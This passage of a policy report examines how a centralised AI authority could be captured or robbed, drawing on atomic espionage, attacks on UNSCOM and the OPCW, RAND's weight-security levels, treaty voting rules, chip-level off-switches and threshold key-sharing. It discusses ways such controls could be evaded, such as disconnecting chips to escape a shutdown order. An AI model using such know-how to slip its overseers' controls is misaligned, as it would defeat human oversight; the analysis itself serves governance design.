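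Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old physicist when he joined the laboratory in early 1944. That October, on leave in New York, he offered his help to Soviet intelligence, and he too reported on implosion. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Moscow could check one man's reports against the other's. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied rough sketches of the moulds that shaped the explosives. His information was worth much less than the physicists'.

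Vetting failed for a different reason in each case. MI5, Britain's security service, had a report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but gave it little weight because it came from the German authorities. The Americans then relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. The Army either missed or disregarded Greenglass's past membership in the Young Communist League at a time when it badly needed machinists. Hall was so young that he had little past to investigate.

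General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what his own work required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that scientists there discuss one another's problems, and he held a regular colloquium. Without those discussions, they probably couldn't have designed the bomb so quickly. Compartments did limit what Greenglass could pass on, but they were little use against Fuchs, whose own job was central to the design work.

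Neither physicist spied mainly for money. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons after the war. Staff at a single approved AI developer could fear an AI monopoly in the same way, especially if the developer belonged to one country, and a check of their debts and foreign travel would not reveal that motive.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, and most historians put the gain at one to two years. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. The gain may have been smaller, because the programme was also short of uranium, which stolen designs could not supply. Lavrentiy Beria, who supervised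 the programme, also made his scientists check the information in case it was false.

Stolen model weights would save a thief more work than stolen atomic secrets saved the Soviet Union, which still had to build reactors and factories. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model almost immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited an estimate that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief's advantage would fade as better models appeared, unless the thief also learned how to train them or could steal again.

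American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet messages, and the government never prosecuted Hall. Historians did not publicly identify the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019. The managers of a central AI project might also go years without knowing that a rival had its secrets.

### Oversight bodies as targets and as cover

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could enter sites that were closed to every foreign intelligence service. UNSCOM borrowed staff and intelligence from governments, and in the later 1990s it intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding weapons. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying. According to the *Washington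 Post*, American agencies had put listening equipment into UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission, and had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for nearly three years.

An operation of that length comes close to capture by a member state, although many of the inspectors were doing honest work. UNSCOM had concentrated access rather than secrets, and it lost its reputation for independence because of the spying. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq let none in again until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before newspapers reported the spying, so the spying doesn't fully explain the break in inspections. But Iraq's accusation that the inspectors were spies turned out to be partly true. The UN's replacement body employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

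In April 2018 Russia tried to hack the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside its headquarters in The Hague. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and an alleged chemical attack in Syria, Russia's ally. Because the OPCW held evidence on both cases in one place, a single intrusion could have shown Russia what the investigators knew. The Dutch expelled the men before they got in, so the OPCW apparently lost nothing. Russia called the visit routine. Dutch officials said the team had earlier taken one of its laptops to Switzerland, near an anti-doping conference, which suggests that oversight bodies were a regular target.

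An AI authority would have to vet its staff closely, and a foreign service could use stolen vetting files to choose whom to approach. The US Office of Personnel Management, which held the background checks for most federal security clearances, disclosed in 2015 that hackers had taken such records on 21.5 million people. It later put the number whose fingerprints were stolen at 5.6 million. Applicants for a clearance list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use so that investigators can judge who is vulnerable to pressure, and the thief could use the files for the same purpose. American officials blamed China, which denied that its government was responsible.

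Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-approved wiretaps. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers had penetrated systems that companies use to handle wiretap requests. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the next month that the hackers had stolen call records and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. They had also compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. China denied involvement.

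Information about wiretaps can reveal which suspected spies the FBI is watching, so the legal requirement made the networks more rewarding to break into. It may not have made them easier to enter, since the public evidence doesn't show that the hackers first got in through the wiretap systems. A mechanism that let an authority monitor or shut down AI chips would also give hackers more to gain from breaking in.

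Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it, and they rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists revealed the arrangement in 2020. The customers had all trusted one supplier from a neutral country, and they lost decades of diplomatic and military secrets.

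The Soviet Union and China were never customers. China would probably be just as wary of a single approved monitoring device for every data centre. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

Nobody can tell from such cases how often central bodies lose secrets, because failed attacks rarely make the news and some thefts remain undiscovered. The attackers wanted many things besides the body's main secret, including staff files and a trusted position from which to eavesdrop. Much published work on AI security, by contrast, is about protecting model weights.

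### What it would take to protect model weights

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers it should stop. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and staff at AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
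| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving the system; four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a sharp reduction unnecessary or impractical.

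A cross-industry group has since turned the top level into draft requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The most important models would stay in enclaves, each inside a single facility, on a network cut off from the outside world. Two people would have to authorise critical operations, and a physical limit would restrict how quickly data could leave. For example, copying out two terabytes of model weights at a limit of ten gigabytes a day would take 200 days, even if the other defences had failed.

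These restrictions suit an isolated research project better than a company that sells its model online to millions of people. They burden even a research project. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the data limit might rule out training a model across several distant sites. They aim to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could activate it within six months of deciding to.

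Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government. This is a point in favour of a national project, which could use official security clearances. An international authority would have no common clearance system.

Limiting outgoing data does much less to protect ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training technique in a short conversation or learn it from a glance at a screen. The paper's main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, as Groves wanted. At its strictest, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures could also slow research and drive away talented people, so a central project would face the same dilemma as Oppenheimer.

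Even a well-guarded project should plan for theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government project have a dedicated team prepare responses to the loss of its model weights and to an internal power grab.

### How well developers protect their models now

The case for concentration is stronger if existing developers are easy to steal from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, citing a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023, but Meta had itself shared that model with outside researchers. The absence of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it.

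In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarised the same report as placing both below level 3. If either version is right, two of the leading developers have defences designed to stop criminals and disgruntled employees rather than foreign intelligence services.

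Distillation, or training a rival model on another model's answers, requires no access to the weights. In September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. China's embassy rejected the accusation. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A central project could largely prevent distillation by keeping its model off the public market, but this would deny the public the model, which is one of the things critics of concentration fear.

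Governments could improve security without merging laboratories. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important step. The paper also recommends that governments share classified warnings with laboratories and help pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Several of its authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells AI security services and could profit from this advice, though independent reviewers checked for bias. A proposal published by IFP, an American think tank, calls for a national programme to make level 5 security available to both government and industry.

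Such help weakens the argument that only a merger can make AI secure. It would also be quicker to arrange than a new institution, and it would avoid putting everything behind one set of defences. But a government might find it hard to bring five companies to level 5 at once, because people with experience of defending against foreign intelligence services are scarce.

### Inspectors with two loyalties

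International inspectors would have to see some of what states most want to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Even counting chips would show inspectors where a country's computing power is and how much it has. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors might need temporary access to code, or they might re-run part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart concede that such a data centre would be hard to build.

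They are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But relying on physical access means an early agreement would probably expose more secrets than one made later, when there may be ways to check a claim without revealing the data behind it.

One country could lose more secrets to inspectors than the other. If American developers had found a much cheaper way to train models, a Chinese inspector who read their code could take the idea home, while an American inspector in China might learn little of use. The country with better methods would therefore have more reason to restrict inspections, even if it was obeying the treaty. Its rival could interpret the restrictions as a sign of cheating.

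An inspector's nationality also doesn't reliably show which government he serves. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who was a UN under-secretary-general, secretly worked for the CIA before he defected in 1978. An authority would have to guard against both staff who reported to their own governments and staff recruited by other governments. Chinese inspectors would also be bound by a 2017 law that obliges Chinese citizens to assist state intelligence work.

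The authority could hardly investigate a Chinese or American applicant's past without help from the applicant's government, which might be the one planting a spy. It would be relying on a government's word, as the Americans relied on Britain's about Fuchs.

The authority could lose fewer secrets by employing inspectors for their whole careers instead of borrowing them. It could also hold fewer secrets, for example by examining saved models in the developer's building instead of demanding copies. If it had to hold copies, it could split the keys among several parties so that no employee could unlock the copies alone.

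Restricting each inspector to one developer's files would help limit theft too, but it could make capture harder to detect. An inspector who sees only those files can't leak other developers' secrets, but also can't notice that the authority is treating a competitor more leniently. Someone would need to compare files across developers to catch that, and a foreign intelligence service would try hardest to recruit that person.

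## Which rules of appointment, voting and funding make capture harder?

A rule that keeps out one captor often helps another. If nobody can dismiss a director for ten years, a president can't replace her with a loyalist, but she also keeps her job if she is secretly working for a developer. The founders of an AI authority would have to decide which captors they feared most, and how much speed, money and expertise to give up to keep those captors out.

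### Choosing and removing the leaders

A faction that can appoint the authority's leaders has little need to bribe them. Staggering the leaders' terms slows such a faction down. If a new president couldn't dismiss anyone, he would need up to three years to appoint a majority of a five-member board with one vacancy a year. He would need up to eight years on a seven-member board with one vacancy every two years, as at the Federal Reserve. Staggered terms also make it slower to replace a board that a company has already captured.

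Founders can also require several parties to agree on each appointment. This keeps out obvious loyalists but lets one party leave a post empty. The World Trade Organization appoints the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus. The United States, which objected to some of their rulings, blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A government that lost a case could then stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that could not be heard. An AI authority could avoid this by keeping officials in post until their successors take over.

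José Bustani would have kept his job as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons if dismissing him had required the votes of two-thirds of all member states. A tribunal with power to suspend his dismissal might also have helped him more than the damages he was awarded fifteen months later. Both rules protect against a hostile member state, but they also slow the removal of a corrupt or incompetent head.

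The best evidence on fixed terms comes from central banks, whose heads face pressure from politicians who want cheap credit. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, though public dislike of inflation may explain both. A year earlier, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found that legal independence explained little about inflation in developing countries, but that inflation tended to be higher where governors changed often. A fixed term therefore gives little protection if member states can push a Director-General into resigning early.

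Limiting the authority's head to a single term removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. But a head who can't stay must look for another job, possibly at an AI developer.

### Money and later jobs

An authority funded by fees from companies may come to depend on the largest of them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision charged fees to the savings banks it supervised. A Senate inquiry reported in 2011 that one bank, Washington Mutual, had provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did little to make the bank correct them before it failed in September 2008. Banks could also switch to another regulator, so the agency could lose a bank's fees by being strict.

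An AI authority funded by fees from five large licensees could depend heavily on each of them. This funding would be less open to capture if a legislature set the fees and developers couldn't choose a different regulator.

Government funding exposes the authority to pressure from its member states. The members could cap each state's share, pay several years in advance and let the old budget continue whenever they can't agree on a new one. These rules would weaken a threat to withhold money, but a secure income gives a captured director less reason to answer questions. There is little direct evidence of how much protection these rules provide.

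Limits on later employment guard mainly against capture by companies. A paid waiting period would be milder than a ban. For an examiner earning $300,000 a year, two years at full pay would cost $600,000, and much of what she knew about unreleased models would be out of date by the time she joined a developer. The patent study by Tabakovic and Wollmann supports the worry about future employers, but it didn't test this remedy.

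### Who can block a decision?

Giving every member a veto stops one state from using the council against another, but it also lets a state block justified action against itself. Suppose a council has two members, states A and B, and needs both votes for every decision. If A invents a charge against a lawful laboratory in B and asks the council to close it, B can vote no and keep the laboratory open. If B later finds real evidence of a secret data centre in A and asks for an inspection, A can block the inspection in the same way.

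Barring the accused state from voting doesn't help a council of two states, A and B, because A could then close B's laboratory alone. If three more states join and judge each case on the evidence, and the council decides by majority, A's false case against B fails by four votes to one. B's request for an inspection passes by the same margin. But A can still control the council by winning over two of the three new members, perhaps with aid or advanced chips.

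Real and proposed bodies have made this choice differently. Two of the examples below involve Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends considering it as a model for an AI project, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty.

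| Body | Voting rule | Who can block a decision alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | No veto over punishing violations | Nobody |
| IAEA Board today | Majority of those voting among 35 governments; two-thirds for the budget | Nobody |
| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Votes in proportion to use; major decisions needed American votes plus 12.5% | The United States |
| Forethought's AI project | Votes in proportion to investment; major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | The United States |
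| MIRI draft | Consensus of the Executive Council | The United States or China |

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the UN an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity. He insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto. American allies had a majority at the UN, so an authority without vetoes looked to Moscow much like one that Washington had already captured. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

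The IAEA's founders gave no state a veto over the agency's findings. Its Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. In June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action, but other governments still learned what the inspectors had concluded.

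The chemical weapons treaty makes it even harder for states to block an inspection. A member can demand an inspection on another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The two states in the dispute can't vote. No state made such a demand in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a serious confrontation.

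### Letting the strongest member lead

Under Intelsat's first agreement, the American share of the votes started at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. Major decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. If a dispute over matters such as the budget or contracts lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought points out that Europe could therefore delay the United States but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

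Those terms were temporary, and the United States had promised to renegotiate them. From 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40% and began to take management away from Comsat, an American company. This is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes give up control on schedule, although the United States had a particular reason to be generous because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

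Forethought's proposed AI project would give the United States 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Major decisions, such as those about the AI's basic goals, its deployment and the release of its weights, would need a two-thirds majority. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly all of the other founders' votes, or support from later members, to reach that threshold. It could make most other decisions alone, which Forethought defends as more feasible and less bureaucratic. But Forethought's examples of major decisions don't include appointments, budgets or contracts, so an American faction might be able to fill the project with loyalists without any allied votes.

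The Forethought draft also provides for renegotiation within five years of reaching AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. By then the United States might no longer need its partners. Britain was once in a similar position. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which Forethought cites as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. Britain gave up its right to withhold consent in January 1948, when it had far less to offer than during the war. Allies would be safer if they renegotiated before the project reached AGI.

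### Article III of the MIRI draft

Article III of the treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the Executive Council control over policy, the budget, inspections and the choice of Director-General. Every proactive decision needs consensus, and any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. With the United States and China as the two members, these rules protect each country from an authority controlled by the other, though they don't guard against a deal between the two. Scher and colleagues also argue that the rules make the treaty's limits hard to weaken under short-term pressure.

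The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall him. Article III contains no separate voting rule for a recall, so consensus appears to apply. China or the United States could then block the recall of a Director-General who served its interests, keeping him in office until his term ended. The other country could veto his orders, but it couldn't force him to investigate something he preferred to ignore.

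Only Council members pay for the regular budget, and each can block it. Article III has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree. Either country could therefore cut off the authority's funding without leaving the treaty, unless the members added a rule automatically extending the previous budget.

When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also act alone to change the computing limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change needs the Council's approval after 30 days. Article III doesn't restrict this power to tightening the rules, so a captured Director-General could try to raise the training limit for a friend. At half their rated speed, about 7,800 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's ceiling, in 30 days, though American and Chinese inspectors would still have to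 approve the run. The Director-General could more easily misuse the power by tightening a limit to stop a rival, and Article III doesn't forbid him to renew the order when it expires. Banning emergency loosening and requiring the Council's approval for any renewal would close both gaps.

Other articles extend the vetoes to inspections and disputes. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections of suspected sites on the chemical weapons treaty, but reversed its default, so that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China can therefore each prevent an inspection of their own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspection team's members. However, each leading state runs its own verification programme, and the technical body may not withhold information from either. This makes it hard for one to cut off the other's access to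 information, but ordinary members have no equivalent right.

A veto also doesn't stop a state from acting alone. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These are supposed to be a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. But if the review needs consensus, the United States could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, and that setting explicit conditions for such actions may limit abuse.

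### Separating the promoter from the regulator

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1974 Congress split it, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency. This is one of the closest precedents for splitting an AI authority, especially for separating a government AI project from its regulator.

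The NRC inherited much of its staff and many of its habits from the old commission. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October, four years after the separation, a presidential commission reported that "some of the old promotional philosophy still influences the regulatory practices of the NRC".

The problem persisted in 2001, when NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year. They then let the owner wait until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only its thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense.

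Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In 2012 Japan created a separate regulator and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new regulator kept many reactors closed for years, and in 2024 it formally refused to let one restart. This is more encouraging than the American record, but the disaster had also changed public opinion, so separation was not the only cause.

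The two cases suggest that separating regulation from promotion is necessary but not enough. Separation gives safety officials a boss who isn't responsible for building anything, but they can still defer to companies. It also does little against a government that controls both agencies. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Both changes may be good policy, but they show how easily politicians can give a regulator some of the promoter's goals again.

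An AI authority could give monitoring, licensing, enforcement and appeals to different bodies. An insider who wanted to close down a rival would then have to deceive or recruit people in several of them. This protects against a faction only if different people appoint the heads of these bodies. It would also slow the authority's work and require more officials to handle secret information. MAGIC, a proposed international facility, would lack even the most basic separation, because it would both build AI and police its competitors.

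### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a single US government project:

- rapid reporting of dangerous capabilities to the leadership, with a protected channel for dissent
- emergency pauses and fixed checkpoints
- a board that can refuse training runs
- separate teams for auditing and for estimating risk
- a geopolitics division that prepares for crises
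- a programme to develop verification technology
- limits on AI systems that do the project's own research

Most of these measures guard against accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse largely sets aside the danger of concentrated power. The board would still make it harder for a project director to act alone. Congress would give it legal power to block a training run at a new scale or the internal use of a finished model. Technical teams would have to present evidence of safety at each checkpoint, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board would decide on technical safety and leave strategy to others.

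Hastings-Woodhouse would choose an AI board's members much as the government chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, which the energy department may reject. An AI board would be much more useful if it could refuse approval, but after the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, that power would probably also let the president dismiss its members at will.

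Protecting employees who dissent helps mainly against capture by insiders. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disputes a safety decision can take it to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process in which a surrogate can speak for an anonymous employee. She concedes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. She would also let any technical employee stop a training run immediately, though a longer pause would need more senior approval. A spy could abuse this power, but a false alarm might delay training by only an hour.

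Forethought is more directly concerned with coups. It asks for four things in any centralised project:

- as little centralisation as possible, for example a partnership with companies instead of nationalisation, and several organisations selling access to the resulting AI
- oversight by legislators and courts, and ideally by allied countries
- formal rules against using AI for the gain of a person or party
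- checks between senior officials, so that no one has too much power to act alone

A determined leader might remove some of these protections. Forethought argues that they are still useful because many people would seize power only if it were easy. It also expects other powerful people to defend arrangements that give them a share of control. This is plausible, but no government has tried such a structure on an advanced AI project. The evidence comes from older institutions, where legislatures and courts have sometimes restrained leaders and sometimes deferred to them.

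### Appeals, expiry dates and the right to leave

Court review is most useful against officials who treat companies or critics unfairly, because judges must give reasons and may be able to see confidential files. The MIRI draft gives developers no right to go to court. Under Article XI, only states can raise a dispute, and the Executive Council judges it. A company whose own government had captured the authority would have nobody to raise a dispute on its behalf.

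Courts are slow, though. A California judge took almost six months to set aside one of the Pentagon's labels on Anthropic. An AI authority's rules could keep a safety pause in force during an appeal, but have it lapse if officials failed to show a judge their evidence within 30 days.

Expiry dates make it harder for a captor to keep its powers by default. Congress put an expiry date on the surveillance powers in Section 702, and in April 2024, when they were about to lapse, it added limits on searches for Americans. If an entire AI treaty expired, that could set off a race, so members might put expiry dates only on the powers most open to abuse, such as the power to interview researchers. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council can change the text.

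A right to leave helps members resist a dominant state, because the authority loses money and reach when they go. Under Article XV of the same draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a state could otherwise leave to build superintelligence. But a small member that left because the authority had become corrupt would face the same requirements. The treaty could instead let such a member leave the authority but keep it bound by the limits on training, with inspectors from another body checking its compliance.

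## Can splitting keys among several parties prevent misuse of the authority's strongest powers?

Voting rules restrain an AI authority only if the people who run its machines respect the result. An engineer with the right password could release a file or change a setting regardless of what the council had decided. Multi-party authorisation builds the rule into the machine, so that an action takes effect only when several independent people or bodies approve it. They usually approve it with digital signatures. Each approver has a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to produce a signature that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. In a k-of-n threshold scheme, an action needs the approval of any k of the n key holders.

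### Which powers need more than one key?

Joint approval would be most useful for four powers:

| Power | What the key holders would approve | If too few of them sign |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing model weights | Decrypting a stored copy for a named recipient | The copy stays locked |
| Licensing AI chips or shutting them down | Permission for the chips to run for a limited period | The chips slow down or stop when the old permission expires |
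| Changing an AI reviewer's instructions | The exact text of the new instructions | The old instructions stay in force |
| Opening inspection data | A request that names the files and the purpose | The files stay closed |

*Governable AI* (2025) describes a way to protect the rules that govern an AI system. An authority could use it to protect its reviewers' instructions. A separate module loads new rules only if they carry a valid signature, and any change to the text makes the signature invalid. The module can also require signatures from any M of N authorised people, such as a majority of a parliament. A director who wanted the reviewers to favour a friend would then need either accomplices among the signers or wording whose effect the signers did not notice.

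Disagreement among the key holders changes nothing when the decision is about weights, instructions or inspection data, but it stops a company's computers when the decision is whether to renew a chip licence. A captor who wants to shut down a rival may therefore need only a few holders to withhold their signatures. If renewal requires seven of nine signatures, any three holders can block it. The authority could instead let chips run until seven holders signed an order to stop, but the chips' owner might then escape the order by disconnecting them from the network.

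### Chips that run only with joint permission

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would check everything that goes in or out and could block work that broke a set of rules. The chip's owner could control the rules alone, or a quorum of states could control them jointly and require several states' approval for any large training run. The processor could also encrypt model weights before they left the device, so that only approved devices could read them. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys.

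The second processor could also stop the chip unless it received a software update about every three months. This would keep the rules current, but whoever signed the updates could remove the requirement for joint approval. The group that signs updates should therefore be at least as hard to corrupt as the group that approves training runs.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes another design, in which thousands of small security blocks are spread through the chip, and the chip fails when their licences run out. As future work, it suggests that several independent bodies might have to agree on each licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which chips would start a training run only after every party had approved the workload.

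None of this was ready in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and gave joint cryptographic approval of training runs the lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody had built a prototype, and it was unclear how to choose the signatories, manage their keys or proceed when one of them didn't respond. The paper rated off-switches on the chip one step higher. Ansari also found that schemes to divide control of remote shutdown between countries existed only as concepts.

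The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the most important hardware features, plus four years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the end of 2026, the features would be widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024, when they thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor within two years and fit it to existing chips. Nvidia's H100 already checks that its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, carries a valid signature, but that protection serves cloud customers and might not withstand a state with physical access to the chip.

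Only three of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include licences enforced through a chip's firmware. An authority created soon would need inspectors to enforce its decisions about chips. It could split control of its stored weights, reviewers' instructions and inspection data much earlier than control of chip licences, because that requires only ordinary servers and key-storage devices that companies already sell.

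### How to split a secret

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to share it. If two people each hold half of a 20-digit key, each has only ten digits left to guess. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in which fewer than a set number of shares reveal nothing about the secret.

The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and calculates points on this line:

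y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, and the holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, they know that the line goes from 10 to 5 in two steps. The change of −5 equals 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

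Holder 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on, so all 11 possible secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits instead of 11. For a threshold of three, they use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves.

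To use a key split by Shamir's method, the holders must reassemble it on some machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and never need the holders again. Threshold signatures remove this danger because each holder calculates part of a signature from their own share, and a computer combines the parts without ever having the key.

The same numbers show why this is possible. Holders 2 and 3 can recover the secret by taking three times holder 2's share minus twice holder 3's: 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. Suppose that signing a message means multiplying the secret by the message's number, say 4. The correct signature is then 7 × 4 = 28, which equals 6 modulo 11. Holder 2 calculates 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, which equals 2, and holder 3 calculates −2 × 5 × 4 = −40, which equals 4. Adding these results gives the correct signature, 6, without anyone reassembling the secret.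 In this toy version anyone could divide the signature by 4 to find the secret, so real schemes use a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse in practice.

An official who created the shares alone could keep a copy of the key. The holders can prevent this by generating their shares together, so that the whole key never exists anywhere. These methods are well past the experimental stage. In June 2024 the Internet Research Task Force, which studies long-term problems of the internet, published a specification for FROST, one kind of threshold signature.

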